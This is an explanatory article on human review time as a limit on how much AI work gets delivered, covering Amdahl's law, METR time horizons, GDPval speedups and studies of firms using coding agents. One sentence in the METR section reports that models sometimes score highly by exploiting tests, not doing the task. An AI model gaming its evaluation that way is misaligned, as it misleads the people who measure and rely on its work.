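# Human review time as a limit on how much work AI can deliver

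## Why would human review limit how much AI work gets done?

When an AI system writes a program, a market analysis or a mathematical proof, an expert usually has to check the result before anyone relies on it. Review hours are the time experts have for this checking, or spend on it. AI systems keep getting faster at producing work, while experts still read and think at about the same speed. Several researchers and AI companies now argue that review hours, more than the speed of the AI, will determine how much of its work is used.

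An expert might need 10 hours to do a task herself. If an AI system does it in a few minutes and she needs 2 hours to check whether the result is right, she can deliver five results in the time one used to take. If next year's system does the task in seconds, she will still deliver five, because checking already fills her 10 hours. The number would rise only if each check took less time or a colleague could check results too. Five results is her review ceiling, the most accepted work that a given number of review hours allows, however fast the AI is.

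The example favors the AI by assuming that every result passes and that the expert spends no time explaining what she wants. In practice, failures and instructions both take up some of her 10 hours, so she ends up below five.

### Amdahl's argument about parallel computers

The reasoning is older than modern AI and comes from computer design. In a conference paper, Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued against the view that the single computer had reached its limits and that progress would have to come from connecting many machines to work on one problem. He complained that "prophets" had been announcing this for more than a decade.

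Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions computers ran went to "data management housekeeping", roughly the work of fetching, arranging and storing data for the main calculation. That share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping also seemed to be serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before it, so extra processors cannot divide the work among themselves. Amdahl thought that a machine built for a single purpose might halve the housekeeping, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. He concluded that parallel machines could reach at most five to seven times the speed of sequential processing.

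The lower figure assumes that housekeeping takes a fifth of the original running time. Even if enough processors shrink everything else to nothing, the job still takes that fifth, so it runs at most five times faster. If housekeeping takes the full 40%, the limit is two and a half times. Amdahl concluded that money spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. His paper contains no equations, and the formula that textbooks call Amdahl's law is a later expression of the same idea.

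In AI work, checking plays the same role as housekeeping. The AI cuts the 10 hours of doing the task to nearly zero, but checking still takes 2 hours. Because that is a fifth of the original 10 hours, the expert in the example can also get at most five times as much done.

The analogy is loose in one respect. Housekeeping was always part of the program, so it could never take longer than the whole program did. Checking someone else's work is partly a new job, which the expert did not have when she did the task herself, so it can take longer than doing the task. If she needs 12 hours to check a result that she could have produced in 10, the AI has slowed her down, even if it worked instantly and made no mistakes.

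The argument also allows for the serial part to change. Amdahl remarked that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, and that it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. He ruled out going much faster without changing the serial part.

### Throughput and latency

Human review limits two kinds of speed in different ways. Throughput is the number of accepted results per week or month. Latency is the calendar time from the start of one task to its accepted result.

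An expert who spends a 40-hour week only checking AI output, at 2 hours per check, can deliver 20 accepted results a week. That total is the same whether the AI takes a few minutes or three days per task, provided that enough copies run in parallel for a finished output always to be waiting for her. A faster AI shortens the wait for each result, in this case from more than three days to a little over 2 hours, but doesn't raise the weekly total. Adding a second expert would double the total to 40, but each result would still take at least 2 hours unless the two could split a check.

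Strictly speaking, only the limit on latency fits Amdahl's argument, because it comes from a step that must follow another and cannot be divided. The limit on throughput is set by the total reviewer time available. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, states that the number of outputs that need review, multiplied by the reviewer time each one takes, cannot exceed that total. People use Amdahl's name for both limits, which does little harm as long as they remember that an organisation can raise the throughput limit by hiring more reviewers.

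*Flow-by-Flow* assumes that hiring, training and better tools add review hours, but more slowly than AI can add output. Scientific publishing offers some support for this. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites eight years of data from a large system for submitting papers to journals. Invitations to review more than doubled, while the share that scientists accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, so the number of reviews stayed about the same. Much of that period came before capable chatbots, so the figures are weak evidence about AI's effect. They do suggest that the supply of expert attention grows little when demand rises, at least where reviewers earn little for it, as in peer review.

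If an AI delivers 25 outputs a week to an expert who can check 20, the backlog grows by five every week. After ten weeks, a new output has to wait behind 50 others, which take two and a half weeks to check. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of offices that use AI for drafts, is based on this mechanism, in which each extra minute spent on one output delays everything behind it. Once the AI produces more than the expert can check, making it faster can therefore lengthen the wait for a given result.

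### What the 50% time horizon leaves out

Much of the discussion about AI progress uses a measure that leaves out the time people spend reviewing AI work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

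To measure an AI's horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has the AI attempt each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of 10 hours therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. On tasks it completes, the AI is typically several times faster than a person.

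Horizons have grown quickly. A Claude model released in March 2024 had a horizon of about four minutes, and one released two years later had a horizon of 12 hours, according to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can evaluate, so sorting good attempts from bad ones takes almost no human review time. That is sensible for a test, but no such program exists for most expert work.

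At the 50% horizon, half of the model's outputs are failures, and the expert has to check every output to find them. Suppose her 10-hour task is exactly at the model's horizon. At 2 hours per check, she spends an average of 4 hours checking for each result she accepts, so she gets two and a half results per 10 hours instead of five. This assumes that a bad output takes as long to reject as a good one takes to accept, and that she throws the bad ones away. METR's score for the model would be the same whether a check took her 2 hours or 2 minutes.

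She may do better than that if she learns which tasks to hand over. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. An expert who could recognise in advance the tasks it always fails would save the time spent checking them. However, METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running the automatic test, so a careful reviewer would reject some outputs that count as successes.

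Even METR's own scoring requires human review. Models sometimes get a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, so several people check the runs METR flags for this before it publishes a score.

In a note by one of the main authors of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) warns that a horizon of a given length does not mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where failures are hard to detect. METR also doubts that longer horizons reduce human work in proportion, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Using horizons to estimate a real speedup would require recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and fixing. METR describes that as nontrivial and as needing much richer data, such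 as screen recordings.

### Who makes the argument

The most prominent statement of this limit comes from Anthropic, which has strong reason to hope the limit is weak. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says it is probably heading towards a future in which AI does most of the work of developing AI while people still set directions and judge results. It applies Amdahl's law to organisations and reports that "human code review has become a new bottleneck" inside the company. It attributes this to the growing amount of code, most of it now written by Claude. Anthropic has noticed the same problem outside coding, where its staff produce far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue.

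This testimony deserves some weight because it comes from insiders, but the essay gives no figures for how long changes wait for a reviewer or how many hours engineers spend reviewing. It also shows that the company has added much more code than before despite the bottleneck.

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports a similar limit. A team building software with the company's coding agent, Codex, found that human capacity for quality assurance became its bottleneck as the amount of code grew. The team has since handed almost all review to other AI agents. This eased the limit because a person no longer has to check each change, but it leaves open what the agents miss.

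Among economists, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the broadest version of this argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power drives down the cost of automation, but verification requires human time and experience, which limits how far its cost can fall. They argue that once AI agents act with wide discretion, "human verification bandwidth" limits growth. They say few people worried about this earlier because the first AI products to spread were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. The limit already existed, but it was far above what anyone needed, and it becomes noticeable as tasks get longer. However, their model assumes that verification is scarce, so it cannot serve as evidence that it is.

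*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) follows Amdahl's law most closely. Its serial part is human judgement, which consists of saying what one wants, checking the output and correcting it. In Liang's simulations, a much better agent that also catches most of its own errors cuts the human effort per unit of work from 0.84 to 0.36, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that he built this proportionality into the model, and calls that step "essentially bookkeeping". He names conditions that would break it, such as automatic tests good enough to replace inspection.

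The argument applies where that last condition holds. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a paper on AI-generated solutions to research problems, calls human review essential for problems that lack reliable automatic evaluation. Checking capacity can also run short where machines do much of the testing. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) writes that a chip-design agent can propose more variants than the test equipment or the engineers can inspect. The number of candidates then rises while the number of accepted changes falls. He proposes counting only accepted changes.

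Achim cites a survey of scientists who say AI saves them time, in which 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. Most respondents still seem to keep a good part of the time they save. But the survey leaves out scientists who don't find that AI saves them time, and its figures are self-reported.

Two forecasts depend on how much human review limits the work AI can deliver. Anthropic expects that, if the trend in time horizons holds, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. Month-long tasks would come next. If half of a system's month-long projects failed, the amount of accepted work it added would depend on how long an expert needed to find the failures. The other, disputed forecast is of uplift in AI research, meaning how many times more a laboratory produces with AI than without it. Even if AI runs the experiments and writes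 the code, the time the laboratory's own researchers need to check the results could limit uplift.

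## How is the limit calculated, and when does the calculation hold?

Both forecasts need a number for how much review holds work back. Amdahl's law supplies one for any job in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't. Let p be the share of the original time that went to the accelerated part, and k the number of times faster that part becomes. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes 1 − p for the unchanged part and p/k for the accelerated part. The overall speedup is

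S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Wang works through a case from chip design in which an agent writes the code for a design change 20 times faster. Writing originally took 20% of the time between the request and the accepted change, and the agent cuts that to 1%. The other 80% is unchanged, so the whole process takes 81% of the original time, a speedup of 1.235. An infinitely fast agent would reach 1.25, so the 20-fold agent already delivers nearly all the possible gain.

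Wang offers the 20% as an illustration, not a measurement. He also points out that the steps in real projects don't all happen one after another. If a draft was already waiting for the reviewer, producing it sooner doesn't make the project finish earlier. If engineers test one part while the agent writes the next, the project finishes earlier even though neither step is faster. The formula is therefore more reliable for calculating hours of work than for predicting calendar time.

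### The review ceiling as a formula

An expert who delegates a task to AI has to specify what she wants and check what comes back. The calculation compares the time each takes with the time she would need to do the task alone. The specification share, a, is the time she spends setting the task divided by her unaided time. The review share, v, is the time she spends checking one output divided by her unaided time. The acceptance rate, q, is the share of outputs that pass review.

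Suppose that she sends each failed output back and the AI tries again from the same instructions, at no further cost to her except the next check. She always checks one output. With probability 1 − q she has to check a second, with probability (1 − q)² a third, and so on. The sum 1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … equals 1/q, so she checks 1/q outputs on average for each one she accepts. Her time per accepted result is a + v/q, and her speedup is

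S = 1/(a + v/q)

The formula does not include the AI's speed. If the AI is fast enough to keep her supplied with work to review, the formula gives her review ceiling as a multiple of what she could do alone.

In the earlier example, the 10-hour task has a 2-hour check (v = 0.2). Adding half an hour for the instructions gives a = 0.05. If half of the outputs pass, each accepted result takes her 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 of the unaided time, a speedup of 2.2. If they all pass, it takes 0.25, a speedup of 4. She would also reach 4 if half the outputs still failed but each check took 1 hour. The checking time v and the acceptance rate q affect the result only through their ratio, so halving v has the same effect as doubling q. But the acceptance rate cannot exceed 1, and once it is close to 1, only quicker checks and instructions can raise the limit much further. Even if checks took no time, the half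 hour of instructions would limit her to a speedup of 20.

She gains much less if she redoes every failed task herself. Her time per result is then a + v + (1 − q), which is 0.75 at q = 0.5, a speedup of only 1.33. If she sends a failed task back to the AI instead, she spends v/q on average before she has a result she can accept, while doing the task herself takes 1. Sending it back therefore takes less time whenever q is larger than v. For a 10-hour task that takes 2 hours to check, this means the AI has to succeed more than one time in five.

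Most experts would probably do something in between and repair the faulty output. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows how much the speedup depends on the time those repairs take. In the example, where half the outputs fail, the speedup would be 4 if repairs took no time and 1.33 if the failed work had to be completely redone. Lijo also states a limit that holds however long repairs take: the speedup cannot exceed the unaided time divided by the time spent specifying, waiting and checking. He counts waiting because a worker who can do nothing else while the AI runs loses that time too.

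### Repeated failures and missed faults

The formula with v/q assumes that each retry has the same chance of passing as the first attempt. METR's results for GPT-5, in which the model always failed some tasks and always passed others, suggest that this is often wrong. Suppose that half of the expert's tasks always pass and the other half never do. The acceptance rate on first attempts is still 50%, but retrying no longer helps. If she gives up after one failure and does the task herself, her speedup is 1.33. If she checks three attempts before giving up, her average time per task rises to 95% of what it would be without AI. If she could avoid delegating the tasks that never pass, her speedup would be 1.6.

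Retries can also go better than the formula implies. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) use the same formula without the specification term. They think it probably penalises the AI too much. After a failure, a professional adjusts the instructions, which makes the next attempt more likely to pass, and she gets quicker at checking a task she has already seen.

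A second assumption is that the expert catches every fault. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst achieved a speedup of 15 and the first only 2.6. But the second analyst missed two errors that someone will have to deal with later.

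In Lijo's model, the chance that a fault stays hidden falls exponentially as the reviewer keeps looking, and a sensible reviewer decides when to stop by weighing her own time against the time an escaped error would take to undo. His example assumes that a fault takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 10 hours to undo if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that threshold, she checks until 0.85% of the drafts she releases still contain a fault, however many were faulty to begin with, so a better AI shortens her review but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work.

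So v depends on how often the AI's drafts are faulty. In the same example, cutting the share of faulty drafts from 30% to 3% shortens the best checking time from about 18 minutes to about 6. For a 90-minute task, the review share falls from 20% to 7%. Another tenfold cut, to 0.3%, brings faults below the threshold at which she should stop checking, and review then no longer limits how much work the AI can deliver. But to be 95% confident that the AI is below that threshold, she would first need to check 352 drafts of that kind and find no faults.

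The exact figures depend on the exponential curve, and Lijo finds that they change under other assumptions. A more robust result is that a reviewer who trusts the AI too much gets faster and lets more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, which could look up each of the nine figures in a brief. When he told it that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when he told it the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test used only one AI model, with the costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't measure how people review.

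*Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices on how time pressure affects human reviewers. When a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. An organisation that tracked only accepted results would record this as a higher acceptance rate. Any measurement of a speedup therefore needs to include an independent count of the errors that reviewers missed.

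### Who may do the reviewing

In an organisation, the calculated limit depends heavily on who may review. Suppose a firm has 80 writers and 20 reviewers, so review makes up 20% of all labour. AI takes over the writing, and its drafts take as long to review as the old ones did. If all 80 writers can become reviewers, the firm has five times as many review hours and can deliver five times as much. If only the original 20 qualify, and they were already reviewing full-time, the firm delivers the same amount as before.

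In the second case, the firm could still dismiss the writers and produce the same output with a fifth of the staff. Output per employee would rise fivefold, just as it does when the writers retrain. This is one reason why productivity can rise without an increase in total output.

Most firms would fall between the two cases. If a quarter of the writers qualify as reviewers, output can double. If all of them qualify but review at half the speed of the original 20, output can triple. If AI drafts take twice as long to review as human ones, all these figures halve. The original reviewers alone could then approve only half of what the firm used to deliver, so the firm would do better to keep some people writing.

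Extra reviewers also have to coordinate with one another. Liang includes this in his model, where coordination slows the project more as the team grows and as each person produces more. Without AI, his example project finishes soonest with a team of 100. With an AI that multiplies each person's output by ten and cuts the human work in the project by nine-tenths, the best team size shrinks to 18, but the shortest completion time falls by only 45%, because the remaining people have so much output to fit together. Liang chose these values himself, so the percentages are weak evidence, but the coordination effect is a reason to doubt that five times as many reviewers would deliver quite five times as much.

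### What happens when the work itself changes

Amdahl's formula holds the size of the job fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that computer users almost never keep it fixed. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, where he worked, had run three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, so Amdahl's formula would have limited the speedups to roughly 110 to 200, but the team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

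They got there by enlarging the problem. A scientist with a bigger machine uses a finer grid or simulates more time steps, and the run takes about as long as before. The team compared this with the time one processor would have needed for the enlarged problem. Serial parts such as loading the program took no longer for a big problem than for a small one. If s is the share of the running time on the parallel machine that goes to serial work, and N the number of processors, the speedup is then

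S = s + (1 − s)N

With 1,024 processors and a serial share of 0.8%, this gives about 1,016.

People who get a faster AI will surely ask it for more work, as Gustafson's scientists did. But his result holds only if the serial part stays the same size as the job grows. If each output needs its own check, five times as many outputs need five times as many checks, so the expert's ceiling stays at 1/(a + v/q).

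Gustafson's reply does apply when the AI can do much more work without requiring more human checking. An engineer might ask the AI for 1,000 versions of a design instead of ten, have software score them, and inspect only the best one. If she spends 20% of her week checking, and the AI does 100 times as much work in the remaining time as she could, his formula gives a speedup of about 80. But that figure includes the work on the 999 designs she throws away. The one design she accepts may be better than the best of ten, but it probably isn't 100 times better.

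A related reply is that people shift their effort towards whatever has become cheap. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this into a model of AI research. AI performs a share α of the tasks, and human researchers move to the tasks that remain. If the AI had unlimited computing power, output could rise to

S = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the researchers produce alone. The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0 the tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's limit: with 80% of tasks automated, output can rise fivefold. Tadepalli's own calibration uses σ = 0.61, which raises the limit for the same 80% to about 62.

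If every output must pass a human check, σ between drafting and checking is zero, because extra drafts cannot make up for a missing check. A laboratory can still substitute by changing which work it does, running more experiments that software can score and fewer that need a senior researcher's judgement. It then gets more done than the fixed proportions would allow, but the research is different and may be worth less.

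Output figures alone do not show how much researchers have shifted their time between coding and other work. In a July note on uplift among Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) examined what an eightfold rise in code output implied. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers move their time to the other work. Coding must then have become at least 23 times faster to produce eight times the code, and overall uplift is 2.75 times. If the two are close substitutes, a much smaller coding speedup could explain the same rise, because researchers would spend almost all their time coding.

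Liang's model gives the most pessimistic answer about growing workloads. For a task of E decisions, he writes human effort as

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E

Here ν is the share of decisions that the AI cannot infer and a person has to specify. The other terms are the effort per decision spent checking, correcting and splitting up the task. Liang concludes that human effort either stays proportional to the size of the task or stops depending on size at all, with no cases in between. He calls this the prediction most likely to be wrong. For example, one high-level instruction might settle many decisions, or an AI might learn during a long task and need fewer explanations as it went on.

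He argues that people need to correct the work regularly because errors compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. To keep the chance of success between checks at 80% or more, a person has to check the work every 22 steps at the 99% rate and every four steps at the 95% rate.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a more hopeful result because they model the AI as carrying out several consecutive steps, with a person checking only the last output. For example, a data scientist might let the AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then check only the report. They assume that checking the report takes no longer than it would if a person had done the earlier steps. The checking time for a chain then doesn't depend on how many steps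 the AI does, and the only drawback of adding a step is a lower chance that the whole chain succeeds.

Suppose a 10-hour task has five equal steps, each check takes 24 minutes, and the AI repeats whatever fails. If the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, checking every step takes about 126 minutes per accepted result. The whole chain succeeds 77% of the time, so checking only the end takes about 31 minutes. If the AI gets each step right only 60% of the time, checking every step takes 200 minutes, while checking only the end takes about 309 because most chains fail.

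The disagreement is about whether a fault in an early step is visible at the end. It is visible if it makes a program crash, but a report built on wrongly matched data can look sound, and the data scientist would have to go back through the steps to find the error, as Liang assumes. Demirer and colleagues find that steps done by AI cluster together in real workflows far more often than they would by chance. That supports their claim that people chain steps, but it doesn't show that a longer chain takes no more time to check.

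### How large is the review share in practice?

These formulas give anything from a loss to a 60-fold gain depending on the inputs, so it is important to measure them. The most direct measurement comes from GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and analysed 220 of the tasks in detail. The professionals reported how long each task took, 404 minutes on average, and others in the same occupation validated the times. Software recorded how long graders took to assess the results, which was 109 minutes on average. The review share is therefore 27%, which limits the speedup to 3.7 even if the AI works instantly and all its outputs pass.

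The speedups calculated for OpenAI's models were far lower. An output counted as acceptable only if a grader rated it better than the human expert's work.

| Model | Rated better than the expert's work | Speedup without any review | Speedup if the expert redoes each failure | Speedup if the AI retries until it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
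| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models and the only one that would have slowed the expert down. Its acceptance rate was far below the 27% review share, so each retry took more of the expert's time than it saved on average. For o4-mini, whose rate was just above that share, it made little difference whether the expert retried or took over. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, as Lijo quotes it, described models as "roughly 100x faster" than experts, but that comparison leaves out review time. With review included, Lijo puts the speedup for GPT-5 between 1.12 and 3.56, depending on how many outputs an expert would accept and how long repairs take.

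Several features of the study make its speedups too low. Many outputs that lost to the expert's work were still usable. Other experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing outputs called only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If an expert rejected only those, she would accept about 82% of all outputs, and retrying would give a speedup of about 2.9. The graders also had to rank two or more pieces of work and justify their choices in detail, which probably took longer than deciding whether one piece was good enough. Finally, the study adds review time only to the AI's work, although firms commonly review people's work too. If the human version also needed 109 minutes of review, the limit would rise from 3.7 to 4.7.

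Other features push the figures up. The tasks came with complete instructions, and the study did not count the time an expert would need to write them. If writing them took 5% of the unaided time, the limit would fall from 3.7 to 3.1. The calculation also leaves out catastrophic mistakes. The 27% review share is uncertain, because another table in the paper puts the average unaided time for the same 220 tasks at 9.49 hours, which would make the review share 19% and the limit 5.2.

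GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models will pass more often. The limit of 3.7 already assumes that everything passes, so better models can raise it only if their work is quicker to check or reliable enough to leave unchecked.

Newer figures from software work suggest that review can take a much smaller share of the unaided time. In a February note, METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of work that seven of METR's technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It estimated that the agent had made the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. At the upper end, total human time was about 8% of the unaided time. That total covers more than review, so review must have taken less than 8%.

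But METR had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for these tasks without AI, rather than timing anyone. If those estimates are too high, the calculated savings are too. The staff also chose which tasks to give the agent, and may have favoured ones that were easy to check. The results are a reason not to apply GDPval's 27% to all work, but they aren't reliable enough to replace it.

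Even a perfectly measured share may be a poor guide to the limit, because it reflects how people work now. In a 2016 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, researchers followed 57 American physicians for 430 hours and found that they spent 27% of the day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work. The researchers recorded what the physicians did, but not how much of it was necessary, so the study doesn't show that 27% of medicine has to stay human, which would mean AI could make doctors at most 3.7 times as productive.

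This error could make the limit too low or too high. If half of the time with patients is customary rather than necessary, the limit doubles to 7.4. If half of the desk work is pointless and a hospital could abolish it without AI, time with patients already makes up 36% of the useful day, and the limit on AI's contribution falls to 2.8.

GDPval's figure of 109 minutes has the same weakness, because it measures how long graders took with the instructions and tools they had. To find the minimum time review requires, researchers would have to plant known faults in AI outputs, give reviewers different amounts of time and help, and record how quickly they could work before they began to miss faults.

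## Has review slowed software firms that use AI?

Software firms are a good place to check whether review time limits how much work AI can deliver, because their tools record when someone proposes a change, when a reviewer responds and when the change goes into the product. Programmers call a proposed change a "pull request". After it passes review, they "merge" it, which means adding it to the shared code.

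Three large studies from 2026 use such records. They make a good case that human review comes under strain once AI agents write much of the code, but a weaker case that review is the main reason firms finish only a little more software than before.

### Hundreds of firms before and after they adopted AI

The largest study of whole firms is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. They used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they dated each firm's adoption of AI by combining direct measures of AI use with activity on GitHub, where programmers store and review code. They distinguished assistants, which complete code that people mostly write, from agents, which write and submit code on their own. Because firms adopted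 these tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at other firms.

The paper's figures changed when it was revised in the autumn. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) describes the version that circulated in October, and Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises the version of 14 November. The percentages are changes after a firm adopted agents. An issue is an entry in a task-tracking program such as Jira, describing a feature to build or a fault to fix.

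| | October version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Firms | over 700 | 655 |
| Recorded work events | 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished issues | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% until merged | +56.1% until approved |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

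The most important revision concerns finished work. In October, Chen and Stratton detected no increase in the rate at which firms completed issues. In November they estimated a rise of 13.7%, which they call borderline. The two results are compatible because an increase of that size can be hard to detect in noisy data. The November version adds five months in which firms had newer agents, but it also covers fewer firms. Either change could have raised the estimates.

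In both versions, pull requests grew faster than finished issues. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that Chen and Stratton found no change in the size or complexity of issues in the October data, which suggests that the gap there did not arise because firms had begun to take on bigger issues.

The November version also estimates that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. The October version reported a 14% rise in the share of employees who review code, which doesn't measure how much reviewing they do.

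Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review took 58.5% longer once a reviewer had picked up the pull request. If review labour rose by the estimated 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, reviewers put only about 6% more labour into each one. Most of the extra time in review was therefore probably spent waiting, for example while an author made corrections. That would fit the October finding that reviewers sent back almost twice as large a share of pull requests as before.

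Chen and Stratton also found that in 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. Woodruff compares this with 17.2% for a reviewer picked at random, but the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so 17.2% may instead be the share of reviews by people who didn't know the code. He argues from the 82.8% figure that a firm can't solve the problem simply by hiring, because its review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. The firm in the earlier example had a similar limit, since only 20 of its 100 employees qualified as reviewers.

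But the 82.8% measures who reviews code now, and a team will naturally send a change to a colleague who knows that part of the system. It doesn't show how much longer a newcomer would take or how many more faults they would miss. If the difference is large, the supply of reviewers could shrink, because programmers usually get to know code by writing it, and agents now write much of it.

Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it unread, but he withdrew that claim when he saw these results. He now thinks review is slow because reviewers are catching bad code. He also points out that firms which pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor measure of outages. In one of Chen and Stratton's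 21 interviews, an engineer said that AI-generated code had caused outages and that the company then began requiring senior approval for such code.

No journal has yet reviewed the paper. Its main estimates are also uncertain because firms chose when to adopt agents, and a firm that was hiring or starting a new product at the time might have produced more code anyway. By March 2026, 95% of the firms had agents, which leaves few non-adopters to compare them with in the most recent months.

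### The simulation to 2031

Chen and Stratton used their model to simulate the next five years. If review stays at its present pace while coding gets faster, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises 341.4%.

Amdahl's formula shows how this one assumption can make such a large difference. Suppose review takes 53% of the combined time and coding takes 47%. If coding becomes 4.4 times faster and review doesn't change, the work takes 0.53 + 0.47/4.4 = 0.64 of the original time, so output rises by 57%. If review also becomes 4.4 times faster, output rises by 340%. These inputs were chosen to match the simulation and don't come from Chen and Stratton, but Chen and Stratton's labour estimates make them plausible. If all the labour that left coding went into review, review's share of the combined labour rose from about 34% to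 about 49% when firms adopted agents.

In this simple version, output could still rise to 89% above today's level as coding time fell towards zero. Output levels off sooner in Chen and Stratton's simulation, so something else must also limit it there. This may be partly because they model AI-written changes as lower in quality, which would mean more corrections for each change that passes.

The first scenario pessimistically assumes that five years of progress in AI will not improve review, though it describes the present fairly well. Infobae reports that 80% of the firms had some form of AI review by March 2026, but that AI wrote only 23% of review comments and took part in 10.8% of pull requests. The second scenario assumes that the rest of the firm can keep up. Testers would have to handle more than four times as much software, and customers would have to want it. The simulation is therefore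 more useful for showing how much output depends on the speed of review than for predicting output in 2031.

Woodruff worries about what managers will do with the larger number. A firm can speed up review with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand a change. It can also let more changes through automatically. Both shorten approval time, and it may take months to tell which happened.

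### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied individual developers instead of firms. It combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on who used AI tools. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI unrecorded.

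AI coding tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on tasks alone. Demirer and colleagues measured coding activity in commits, which are saved sets of related changes. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

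Comparing 180% for commits with 30% for releases somewhat overstates the loss. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents cannot release software themselves. The 30% therefore covers only autocomplete and interactive agents. The matching figure for commits is 140%, which still leaves a large gap.

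Review can explain only part of the gap between the increase in code written and the increase in software released. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Most of the drop comes before developers submit the code for review. Some of that drop may not be lost output, if AI uses more lines to do the same thing. Review could have contributed to the later drop from 65% to 20%, but so could testing and decisions about when to release.

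Many of these projects may have no separate reviewer, because the data come mainly from public code and a developer working alone on a public project can merge her own changes. Demirer and colleagues checked some results against limited data from private projects, but say their study misses most software that companies build for internal use or sell to other companies, where formal review is more common.

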